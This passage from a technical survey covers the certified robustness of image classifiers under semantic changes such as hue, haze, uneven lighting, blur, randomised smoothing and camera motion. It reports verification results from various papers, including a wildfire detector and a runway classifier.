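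These bends make it difficult to cover a wide range with a single proof. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier based on linear bounds succeeds in one pass, its proof also covers every weighted average of the images in the set. A pure red pixel turning green passes through bright yellow, but the average of red and green is a dark olive, which no change of hue can produce. For a full turn of the colour wheel, the average of six copies spaced 60 degrees apart is exactly the greyscale version of the photograph, so one pass could succeed only if the network also recognised the greyscale image.

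Splitting the range avoids most of these averages, because the hues within each piece are similar and the bends matter less. A few pieces were enough for the colour changes, but Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that rotation would have needed about 40,000. They reduced the computation with implicit splitting, which calculates each neuron's range separately for every piece, merges these ranges, and builds one shared set of linear bounds from them. With 100 implicit pieces inside each half-degree interval, the average provable rotation for one MNIST network rose from 0.6 to 46 degrees.

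### What Semantify-NN proved

The experiments used 200 random test images and small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. For each image, Mohapatra and colleagues found the largest change for which they could prove that the network's answer stays the same. They report the average of these changes rather than certified accuracy. The ball in the table lets each pixel vary within its own range. The last column gives the average smallest change that fooled the network in a grid search. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

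| Network and change | Ball | Extra layers | Layers and splitting | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected: hue | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional: hue | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| GTSRB, fully connected: hue | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional: saturation | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional: lightness | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

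For most of these networks, the largest change proved safe is close to the change that breaks them, so little uncertainty remains. For brightness and contrast together, Mohapatra and colleagues capped the contrast change at 1, 3 or 5 per cent and searched for the largest brightness change they could prove safe.

However, the experiments test each image against only one randomly chosen wrong label, which is easier than ruling out every wrong label. The CIFAR-10 networks classify only 60 to 70 per cent of unchanged images correctly. The averages also don't show how many images would pass at any particular setting. A hue shift of 139 degrees moves the red border of a traffic sign past green on the colour wheel, so it is debatable whether the network should still give the same answer.

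### Haze

Haze fades a photograph towards a single colour. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe uniform haze with a density $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and a haze colour $C$:

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)x + \epsilon C.$$

This is linear in $\epsilon$, so they could pass it to Marabou, a complete verifier. They also give formulas for contrast and Gaussian blur, but test those only at sampled levels. Their contrast formula, $(x-0.5\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$ with clipping, is not linear in $\epsilon$ because it divides by $1-\epsilon$. Substituting $a = 1/(1-\epsilon)$ turns it into $0.5 + a(x-0.5)$, which the brightness and contrast layer above can represent. The weights of a Gaussian blur involve exponentials, which no such simple substitution removes.

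A proof can find failures that testing misses, as one CIFAR-10 image shows. A network with 49 per cent accuracy correctly classified a truck in thin haze, misclassified it as a car at a density of 0.0723, classified it correctly again at 0.18, and misclassified it as a bird at 0.365. Testing found only the last failure because it halves its search interval at each step and, after a correct answer, searches only denser haze. Marabou covered the whole range and found the earlier failure. The two methods agreed on all 30 traffic-sign images, so such disagreements may be uncommon.

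Robustness to noise was also a poor guide to robustness to haze. For one traffic sign, the first of two networks failed under less noise than the second (an L∞ radius of 0.002, against 0.006) but withstood more haze (up to 0.623, against 0.525).

High robustness to haze can be misleading as well. At a density of 1, every image is the same solid colour, and the two most accurate traffic-sign networks both classified this blank image as the same speed-limit sign. As a result, their classification of signs with that limit seemed almost unaffected by haze.

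### Uneven light

Light is often stronger on one side of an image than on the other. In medical imaging, a smooth variation of this kind is called a bias field. Imperfect magnets cause it in MRI scans, and Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, trace it in chest X-rays to faults in how the image was taken. A bias field of order $k$ multiplies the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of an $n$ by $m$ image by a polynomial:

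$$x_{ij}' = x_{ij}\sum_{t=0}^{k}\sum_{g=0}^{k} a_{tg}\Big(\frac{i}{n}\Big)^t\Big(\frac{j}{m}\Big)^g.$$

The pixel's position and original value are known, so the result is a weighted sum of the coefficients $a_{tg}$, which a single extra layer can compute. A polynomial of order 0 multiplies every pixel by the same number, as a contrast adjustment does. One of order 3 has 16 coefficients. Henriksen and Lomuscio also allow a second polynomial that adds light, whose order-0 version is the brightness shift.

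*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021) applied the multiplicative version to CIFAR-10, the much larger photographs of ImageNet, and MRI scans. The tool could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, though these figures do not show for what share of images it finds a proof.

The polynomial lets some pixels change much more than others. A CIFAR-10 test in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) has 16 coefficients, each of which can vary by 0.06. With the formula above, pixels near the top-left corner can change by about 6 per cent, those in the centre by 21 per cent and those in the opposite corner by 96 per cent. This difference comes from where the coordinates start and doesn't reflect how real lighting behaves.

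Loose bounds are also a problem during training. When Henriksen and Lomuscio trained networks to resist bias fields, replacing interval bounds with linear bounds raised certified robustness by up to 31 per cent.

### Blur and camera shake

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. Convolution applies the kernel at every position in the image. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers filters such as averaging over a square of pixels. The square's width is a whole number and cannot exceed the image, so a program can run the network on every possible result. Checking every result no longer works when the strength of the blur varies continuously.

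Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, handle this case with a kernel that changes linearly with its strength $z$. For camera shake along a 45-degree diagonal, the 3-by-3 kernel is

$$K(z)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&z/3\\0&1-2z/3&0\\z/3&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $z=0$ the kernel leaves the image unchanged, and at $z=1$ it averages three pixels along the diagonal. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and its two diagonal neighbours have 0.3, the new value is $0.9-0.4z$. For any kernel of the form $K(z) = Az+B$, convolving an image $I$ gives $(I*A)z + I*B$. Two ordinary convolutions therefore give all the weights of the extra layer, and the verifier has only one input, $z$, to split.

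Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. The table gives the number of images proved robust.

| Change | 3×3 kernel, $z$ up to 0.2 | 3×3, $z$ up to 1 | 9×9, $z$ up to 0.2 | 9×9, $z$ up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (equal weights) | 46 | 32 | 46 | 10 |
| Camera shake at 45° | 46 | 40 | 46 | 17 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 46 | 40 |

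No case timed out, and the verifier found a counterexample for every image it could not verify. An older method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented, verified none of the images, even for a 3-by-3 kernel. It tries to cover every possible kernel with weights between 0 and 1 by letting each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values nearby, which again produces a set that is far too large.

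The linear kernel doesn't model weaker camera shake realistically, though. At $z=0.2$, a 9-by-9 shake kernel blends 80 per cent of the sharp photograph with 20 per cent of a strongly blurred one. A real camera that shook less would leave a shorter streak instead of a fainter long one. Covering real shakes of different lengths and angles would require running the verifier on many kernels.

Research from 2025 and 2026 broadens the range of filters. Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025), in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, verify networks against changes to the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2025) reports proofs for 78 per cent of 5,508 problems involving coordinated changes, although the problems include audio and healthcare data as well as images. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with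 Dual Perturbations* again uses general kernels but adds independent pixel noise, since real images can suffer from both kinds of change at once.

### A wildfire detector

In one industrial project, the formula came from the maker of the sensor. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified a network that the defence company Elbit Systems uses to detect wildfires from the air. The network takes two infrared frames of 25 by 25 pixels, an earlier background and the current view, and returns a confidence that a new fire has appeared. The tests used simulated fire signals added to real flight recordings.

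The first property is that a stronger fire should not make the detector less confident. An extra layer multiplies the fire's signal by a factor from 1 to 2, and the confidence must never fall below its value at a factor of 1. The verifier settled all 2,011 cases, proving the property for 1,134 and finding counterexamples for the other 877 (44 per cent). The property compares each value only with the starting point, so even in a proved case the confidence could rise and then partly fall. Still, this requirement is closer to what an operator wants than requiring the label to stay the same under pixel noise.

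The second property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over a 5-by-5-pixel patch, slightly differently in each sensor. The manufacturer's formula for this blur is too complicated for the verifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it. The verifier had to cover four parameters in all, describing the fire's position within the pixel, the width of the blur and the fire's intensity. With a limit of four hours per case, it proved the property in 548 cases, found violations in 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. These total 2,011 cases, although the description of the set-up gives 1,698.

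Refaeli and colleagues found that the surrogate's errors were below the sensor's noise level, but they measured those errors on samples and leave verifying the surrogate to future work. Their proofs therefore hold for the patches that the surrogate produces. The proofs extend to the manufacturer's formula only if the surrogate is also accurate between the samples and the detector tolerates the remaining error.

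### Shadows, glare and dusk

Most of these formulas change the whole image in the same way or vary smoothly across it. A third-order polynomial cannot produce the sharp edge of a moving shadow, whose position depends on the sun and on objects that may be outside the frame. When glare overloads the sensor and a patch of sky reaches the maximum value of 1, the photograph loses any clouds there, and reducing the brightness only turns the patch a uniform grey. At dusk, the colour of the light changes, headlights come on, and the camera produces noisier images.

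Haze is more complicated than its formula because it hides distant objects more than near ones, and an ordinary photograph doesn't record distance. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze needs complex models, and they leave raindrops on the lens to future work. Instead of using a formula, some researchers learn lighting changes from photographs of the same scene under different light.

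## Statistical certificates for large classifiers: randomised smoothing

The deterministic proofs described so far follow the calculation through every layer of the network, so larger networks take longer to verify and tend to give looser bounds. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size and architecture hardly matter. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image and takes the majority label. The size of the majority determines how far the image can change before that label could change.

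### From a vote to a radius

The methods in this section build on a result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. From any classifier $f$ they construct a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

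The noise $\eta$ follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each pixel value. Suppose the winning label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other label at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point that has a share $p$ of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9 per cent confidence, the true share is at least 90 per cent, so every other label has at most 10 per cent. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the radius is 0.64.

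The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter asked which classifier with the same vote shares would lose the most votes to such a shift. With two labels, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the shift. In the example this boundary lies 0.64 from the centre of the cloud, so a shift of 0.64 brings the vote to an exact tie, and no classifier with the same vote share reaches a tie at a smaller shift. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

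Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so the method relies on sampling. Certifying a large radius requires many samples. If 1,000 copies all agree, the certified radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 2.5σ, and with 100,000 it is about 3.8σ.

This certificate is stronger than the earlier random test of 3,000 angles, which could miss a narrow band of failures. Sampling error can make the estimated vote share wrong, but if the estimate is right, the guarantee covers every image within the radius. Narrow bands of failures in $f$ are harmless as long as they don't change the majority.

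On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1 and 12 per cent at 3. The largest radius is less than half of 6.3, the distance produced by moving a white stroke by one pixel. Smoothing with pixel noise therefore can't directly certify most changes that people would call a shift or a rotation.

### Noise on the parameters

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds the noise to a transformation's parameters instead. To certify a transformation $\psi$, the classifier applies $\psi$ to the image with many random parameter values $\beta$ and takes a vote over the predictions. The formula for $R$ stays the same, but the radius is in units of the parameter. For a rotation, with a standard deviation of 30 degrees and a 90 per cent majority, the radius would be about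 38 degrees.

The result holds directly only if two changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind:

$$\psi_\beta(\psi_\gamma(x))=\psi_{\beta+\gamma}(x).$$

Suppose the camera delivers an image that has already undergone a change of size $\gamma$. The classifier then applies its own random change $\beta$, and the network receives $\psi_\beta(\psi_\gamma(x))$. If the rule holds, this is the original image with a change of $\beta+\gamma$, so $\gamma$ only shifts the centre of the noise, as a change to the pixels did before.

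Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always has the same effect as applying it once with some other parameter value. This condition is broader than the additive rule because the new value need not be the sum of the original two. They also require the rule for finding this value to be smooth and reversible. Gaussian blur satisfies the additive rule if its parameter is the squared radius of the kernel, so a blur of 9 followed by a blur of 16 is the same as a single blur of 25.

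Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues write the change as $e^k(x+b)$, so applying $(k_1,b_1)$ and then $(k_2,b_2)$ gives

$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big)=e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\big).$$

The contrast values add up, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness change. This changes the width of the brightness noise as well as its centre, and Li and colleagues derive a correction for this.

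Small details of the transformation can break the rule. Shifting by whole pixels is additive if the image is mirrored at its edges, but not if black fills the gap, because shifting back cannot restore what left the frame. Li and colleagues also leave out Semantify-NN's clipping, which would break the rule for overexposed photographs.

### Why rotation breaks the rule

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30 degrees. Each rotation interpolates between pixels, so two rotations blur the image twice. For example, suppose a row of five pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting it right by half a pixel, by averaging each pixel with its left neighbour, gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Both results move the bright spot by one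 pixel, but the L2 distance between them is 0.61.

Fischer and colleagues handle this interpolation error with two layers of smoothing. The outer layer takes a vote over random rotation angles. At each angle, an inner vote over copies with added pixel noise makes the answer robust within a small L2 radius $E$. If the interpolation error is smaller than $E$, it cannot change the inner vote, and the outer vote behaves as if rotations composed perfectly. But the sample counts multiply, so on CIFAR-10, 200 angles with 15,000 noisy copies each require three million runs of the network for one image.

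The bound $E$ is itself partly statistical. In one version, Fischer and colleagues estimate it from training images and expect it to hold for about 99 per cent of new ones. For ImageNet, searching all the angles an attacker might choose would have taken too much computation, so they used the largest error among ten random angles. They acknowledge that the ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against random rotations, not the worst one.

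A certificate for a test image covers rotated copies of that image, but a deployed classifier may receive a photograph that is already rotated, without the original. This makes no difference with an Lp ball, because if the received image is within the radius of the original, the original is also within the radius of the received image. But turning a rotated photograph back does not restore the original. Another version, by Fischer and colleagues, therefore uses intervals to enclose every original that could have produced the photograph, and bounds the error over all of them. On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier was correct for 82 per cent, and for 81 per cent they could certify that the original would have received the same label. The intervals can become very loose, and the reported results for this version cover only MNIST.

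Li and colleagues avoid rotating twice. They rotate the original image to a series of closely spaced angles $\alpha_i$ and use ordinary pixel noise to certify an L2 ball around each rotated copy. The whole range is safe if these balls cover the curve of rotated images. This is the case if every copy gets the right label and

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_i\ \|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 < R,$$

where $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is the image rotated by $\alpha$ and $R$ is the smallest of the certified radii. To bound the left side, they measure distances on a second, finer grid of angles and add a margin for the gaps, based on a proven Lipschitz bound like DeepG's. This part of the calculation is deterministic and does not involve the network, so its results can serve for any number of networks. In one CIFAR-10 setting, with 556 angles and 200 finer points in each gap, it took under two seconds per image.

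### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each collection at 99.9 per cent confidence. They used 100,000 random copies per image for brightness, blur and shifts, and up to 10,000 for each sampled angle or scale. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unchanged ImageNet photographs, where an ordinary network reaches 74.4 per cent.

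| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 16 (CIFAR-10) or 36 (ImageNet) | 63.6 | 51.6 | 59.2 |
| Shift of up to 20 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 100 pixels (ImageNet) | 80.8 | 50.0 | 72.6 |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 30.4 | 46.2 |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8 | 26.4 | 50.8 |

Smoothing against brightness changes lowers the network's accuracy only a little, but smoothing against rotation and scaling lowers it a great deal, probably because the network has to recognise photographs covered in pixel noise. For scaling, this loss outweighs the benefit in practice. Smoothing provided a guarantee for 26.4 per cent of images, but under the strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed ImageNet network had an accuracy of only 36.4 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for the ordinary one. For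 brightness, smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 18.4 to 70.4 per cent.

On small images and narrow ranges, smoothing has only a modest advantage over deterministic proofs. For CIFAR-10 rotations of 10 degrees, Li and colleagues certified 70.6 per cent of images with smoothing, while DeepG, FGV and Super-DeepG certified 63 to 65 per cent on other networks. The gap was much wider at 30 degrees, where smoothing certified 63.6 per cent and DeepG, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, certified 10.6 per cent.

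Smoothing also scales better to several parameters than deterministic methods do. To cover a combination of blur, shift in two directions, brightness and contrast, a deterministic method would have to divide a five-dimensional box. Li and colleagues still needed only 100,000 samples per image for this combination, and certified 32.8 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

Fischer and colleagues report lower figures, which they corrected after finding a bug in their original code. In a typical setting, they certified 25 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, taking almost six minutes per image. On ImageNet they certified 6 per cent, with an error bound that should hold for 99 per cent of images, and this result applies only to random rotations. The same method reached 50 per cent on a version of ImageNet with ten categories. The researchers conclude that the robustness of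 the underlying network, not the size of the image, limits the results.

### Other deformations and surrogates

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) extends smoothing to almost any movement of the pixels. One version adds noise to the displacement of each pixel separately. It covers rotations, shifts and local distortions, but only tiny ones. On CIFAR-10 it certified 60 per cent of images for displacements with a total L2 norm of 2 pixels, whereas shifting all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel gives a norm of 32.

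The other version adds noise to a few parameters of the movement. It certified 91.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 39 per cent of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, using about 100,000 samples per image. These figures are higher than those of Li and colleagues, but they rest on an easier assumption. *DeformRS* combines the change and the noise in one formula and resamples the original image once, which avoids interpolating twice. A classifier that receives an already rotated photograph does not have the original to resample. Alfarra and colleagues note that the earlier results are not directly comparable because the threat model is different.

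Some changes, such as pixelation and zoom blur, which streaks a photograph outwards from its centre, follow no convenient rule for composition. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a surrogate network to imitate such a change and proves a bound for the surrogate. As with the simulated sensor blur in the wildfire project, whether the bound holds for the real change depends on how closely the surrogate matches it.

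More recent papers apply the vote to new kinds of models and changes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that process both images and text. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces random noise with synthesised views of a radar image from other positions. With the same number of samples, this method resisted attacks better than ordinary smoothing and also improved accuracy on clean images. However, the robustness results cover only particular attacks and are not certificates.

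### The price, and the objection from aviation

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, as *Position* (2025) also notes. To keep the guarantee, the system must run the vote for every decision, and it must abstain if the vote is too close. Fischer and colleagues measured five to seven seconds per ImageNet photograph for a vote of 1,000 rotated or shifted copies, with most of that time spent producing the copies. Certification takes longer, at roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph for Li and colleagues.

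At 99.9 per cent confidence, up to one in every 1,000 certification attempts could, on average, produce a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA therefore rule out smoothing for their runway detector.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter accept that relying on sampling is a major drawback, but reply that the procedure can succeed with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. In the example with 90,300 votes for "cat", reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63. A risk that small may well be smaller than the risk that the transformation misrepresents the camera, which affects deterministic proofs just as much.

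This answers the worry about sampling error well, but aviation has other reasons for caution. The aircraft would have to complete a vote for every camera frame, and the regulator would have to approve a component whose output depends on random numbers. The standard method also assumes the output is a single label, whereas a runway detector must report a position. However, insisting on a deterministic proof currently means accepting much smaller networks or narrower ranges.

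## Moving the camera: traffic signs, runways and reconstructed scenes

The methods described so far alter an existing photograph. A camera that moves takes a new one, and the old photograph may not contain enough information to predict it. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 centimetres to the side. A point's shift across the image equals the focal length times the movement, divided by the point's distance. A post 2 metres away therefore shifts by 50 pixels, while a house 50 metres away shifts by only 2. Because of this difference, called parallax, the post now hides a different part of the house and uncovers some wall that the old photograph didn't show.

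Turning the camera on the spot is simpler. If the centre of the lens stays in place, near and far points move together in the image, and nothing hidden behind an object comes into view. Only the edges of the image show something new. For any other movement, a verifier needs some information about the shape of the scene.

### Flat scenes

Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, avoid parallax by assuming that the part of the scene that matters is flat. This is roughly true of traffic signs, road markings and runways. Two views of a plane differ by a homography, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight and that a 3-by-3 matrix can represent:

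$$H = K\Big(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K^{-1}.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the camera's focal length and the position of the image centre. $R$ is the camera's rotation and $t$ is its change of position. The vector $n$ is perpendicular to the plane, and $d$ is the plane's distance from the first camera position. To move a pixel at $(u,v)$, we multiply $H$ by the column $(u,v,1)$ and divide the first two entries of the result by the third. The third entry represents depth, and dividing by it produces perspective. For the rotations, shears and shifts of earlier sections, the third entry is always 1.

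If the camera only turns, $t$ is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane. The result then holds for a scene of any shape, and the verifier needs only the camera's parameters. If the camera changes position, the verifier also needs the plane's location.

### One pixel during a turn

Consider an image 64 pixels wide, taken with a focal length $f$ of 100 pixels, and measure positions from its centre. When the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$ (a yaw), the pixel at $(a,b)$ takes its value from this point of the original image:

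$$u_0 = f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + a\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - a\sin\psi},\qquad v_0 = \frac{f\,b}{f\cos\psi - a\sin\psi}.$$

For the pixel at (20, 10), the source point moves to (29.3, 10.2) after 5 degrees and to (39.0, 10.5) after 10. The image extends 32 pixels from its centre, so beyond about 6.4 degrees the source point lies outside the photograph and the software has to fill in a value. The source point moves 19.0 pixels sideways over the 10 degrees, but for a pixel equally far to the left of the centre it moves only 17.7, so the turn stretches the two sides of the picture differently.

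Durand and colleagues bound each pixel's value with PWL, whose final correction needs a Lipschitz bound on the slope. Such a bound can be impossible because the denominator reaches zero when $\tan\psi = f/a$, which is 78.7 degrees for the first pixel. At that angle, the pixel's line of sight is perpendicular to the original viewing direction, and its source point is infinitely far away. The source point moves by 2 pixels per degree at a turn of 10 degrees, but by about 12,000 pixels per degree at 78 degrees. Its speed is unbounded on any range that includes 78.7 degrees.

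Choosing a range of turns that excludes the critical angle avoids this problem. In the tests, the critical angle was between 72 and 90 degrees for every pixel, while the widest turn was 20 degrees. Within such a range, the sideways speed can be highest only at one of the two ends or at one other angle given by a formula, so the program has to check only three values. Forward movement has a similar critical distance, which depends on the camera's height above the plane.

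Durand and colleagues also made PWL faster, for example by processing pixels in parallel. Since the original PWL cannot handle perspective, they compared the two versions on flat rotations. On CIFAR-10, the time fell by 89 per cent for rotations of 5 degrees, from 910 to 99 seconds, and by 40 per cent for rotations of 20 degrees. The area between the bounds shrank by about 1 per cent at 5 degrees and by up to 7 per cent at 20 degrees, so the gain is mainly in speed.

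### Benchmark networks and a runway classifier

The table gives the percentage of images for which Durand and colleagues proved that existing networks from the verification competition keep the right answer. They used 100 images from each collection.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down), 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
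| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Rolling the camera around its line of sight has exactly the same effect as rotating the flat picture, and in this set-up moving the camera sideways has exactly the same effect as shearing it. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks did best on these two changes. Durand and colleagues suggest this is because training often includes such changes and noise approximates them better than it approximates changes in perspective.

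The distances in metres in the table should be read with some caution. A handwritten digit has no camera position, so the researchers chose a focal length that gave reasonable changes. Their formulas for movement also treat the picture as lying on the ground in front of the camera. That suits a road marking, but a traffic sign stands upright. If a camera facing the sign moves sideways, the sign shifts across the image without slanting.

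The zeros for traffic signs do not prove that the networks fail, because the pixel bounds also allow images that no camera movement can produce. The verifier, VENUS, also ran out of time on 178 traffic-sign cases. The share of MNIST images proved robust to yaw fell from 76 per cent at 1 degree to 25 per cent at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range. Splitting made a large difference for flat rotations, so it could raise these figures too.

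Turning the camera leaves a gap at the edge of the image, and the choice of pixels to fill it also affects the result. For CIFAR-10 and a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, filling the gap with black gave proofs for 34 per cent of images, while mirroring the picture at its edge gave proofs for 42 per cent. The mirrored border looks more natural, but it is not what the turned camera would have seen. For the traffic signs, mirroring made no difference.

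The runway study used a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help the pilot decide whether to continue the landing. Its developers trained it on LARD, a collection of images of landing approaches, without trying to make it robust. Durand and colleagues certified only 16 per cent of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. As with the traffic signs, these low shares may reflect loose bounds as well as a fragile classifier. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in under two thousandths of a second, so even for certified images the guarantee covers only a tiny part of the approach.

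The flatness assumption suits a runway, but the buildings and trees around it lie outside its plane. *CamFlow+* (2026) shows that, in ordinary video, aligning neighbouring frames with a single homography leaves more visible errors in scenes with parallax than using a more flexible motion model does.

### Bounding every view of a reconstructed scene

Scenes with depth need a three-dimensional model. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that software fits to photographs taken from many positions. Each blob has a centre, a shape, a colour and an opacity. The paper's program, AbstractSplat, takes a continuous range of camera positions and computes a lowest and a highest colour for every pixel.

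To draw an image from one position, a renderer first projects every blob onto the image. It then calculates how opaque blob $i$ is at pixel $u$:

$$a_i = o_i\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (u-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(u-\mu_i)\Big).$$

Here $o_i$ is the blob's own opacity, $\mu_i$ is its projected centre and the matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes its projected shape. Finally, the renderer adds up the colours $c_i$, with less weight on blobs that have others in front of them:

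$$\text{colour} = \sum_i a_i c_i \prod_{j\text{ in front of }i}(1-a_j).$$

This formula accounts for parallax and occlusion. Linear bounds work well for most of the calculation, but less well for the inverse of $\Sigma_i$ and the order of the blobs.

The usual formula for the inverse divides by an uncertain number, which can make the bounds very wide. Li and colleagues instead start from the inverse of one fixed matrix in the middle of the range and add correction terms that need only addition and multiplication. They also bound the error from stopping after a few terms. In a small example, this method reduced the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 found by sampling.

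Long, thin blobs remain a problem because their matrices are almost impossible to invert. For one such blob, an uncertainty of less than 0.004 in each entry of $\Sigma$ let an entry of the inverse range from 38 to 52. Retraining one scene with a penalty on thin blobs made its bounds much tighter. The penalty makes the scene easier to verify, much as Certified Geometric Training does for a network. But the scene is supposed to represent something real, so it's also necessary to check that the pictures remain accurate.

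The order matters because moving the camera can change which blob is in front. A later paper with the same main title, *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple example. Two white blobs have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 and lie at depths $x$ and $x+1$, where $x$ is between −1 and 1. The first is always in front, so the brightness is always $0.8 + 0.2\times0.5 = 0.9$. The interval method places the first blob between −1 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. Because these ranges overlap, it allows either order and gives brightness bounds of 0.6 and 1.2, the upper of which is brighter than white.

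AbstractSplat compares the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them. The difference between the two depths is always −1, so the comparison has only one possible result and the bound is exactly 0.9. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of blobs, so the program divides the image into small tiles and the blobs into batches for a GPU.

The next table shows some of the tests by Li and colleagues. The mean gap is the average distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colour. It ranges from 0 to 1.73, which allows any colour from black to white. The last column gives the gap found by rendering images from random positions, which can only underestimate the true range.

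| Scene | Blobs | Camera movement | Time | Mean gap, computed | Mean gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | yaw of 5.7° | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 m along one axis | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 5 cm along one axis | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 2 mm along any axis | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | roll of 0.06° | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

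The images are small, from 72 by 72 to 200 by 200 pixels. As Li and colleagues say, the method scales to more than 750,000 blobs, and its bounds are sound at that size. But in the three largest scenes, the computed gap is 12 to 20 times the sampled one, even for very small movements. The first two tests came much closer because the researchers divided the movement into 10 and 200 pieces, whereas they used a single piece for the three largest scenes.

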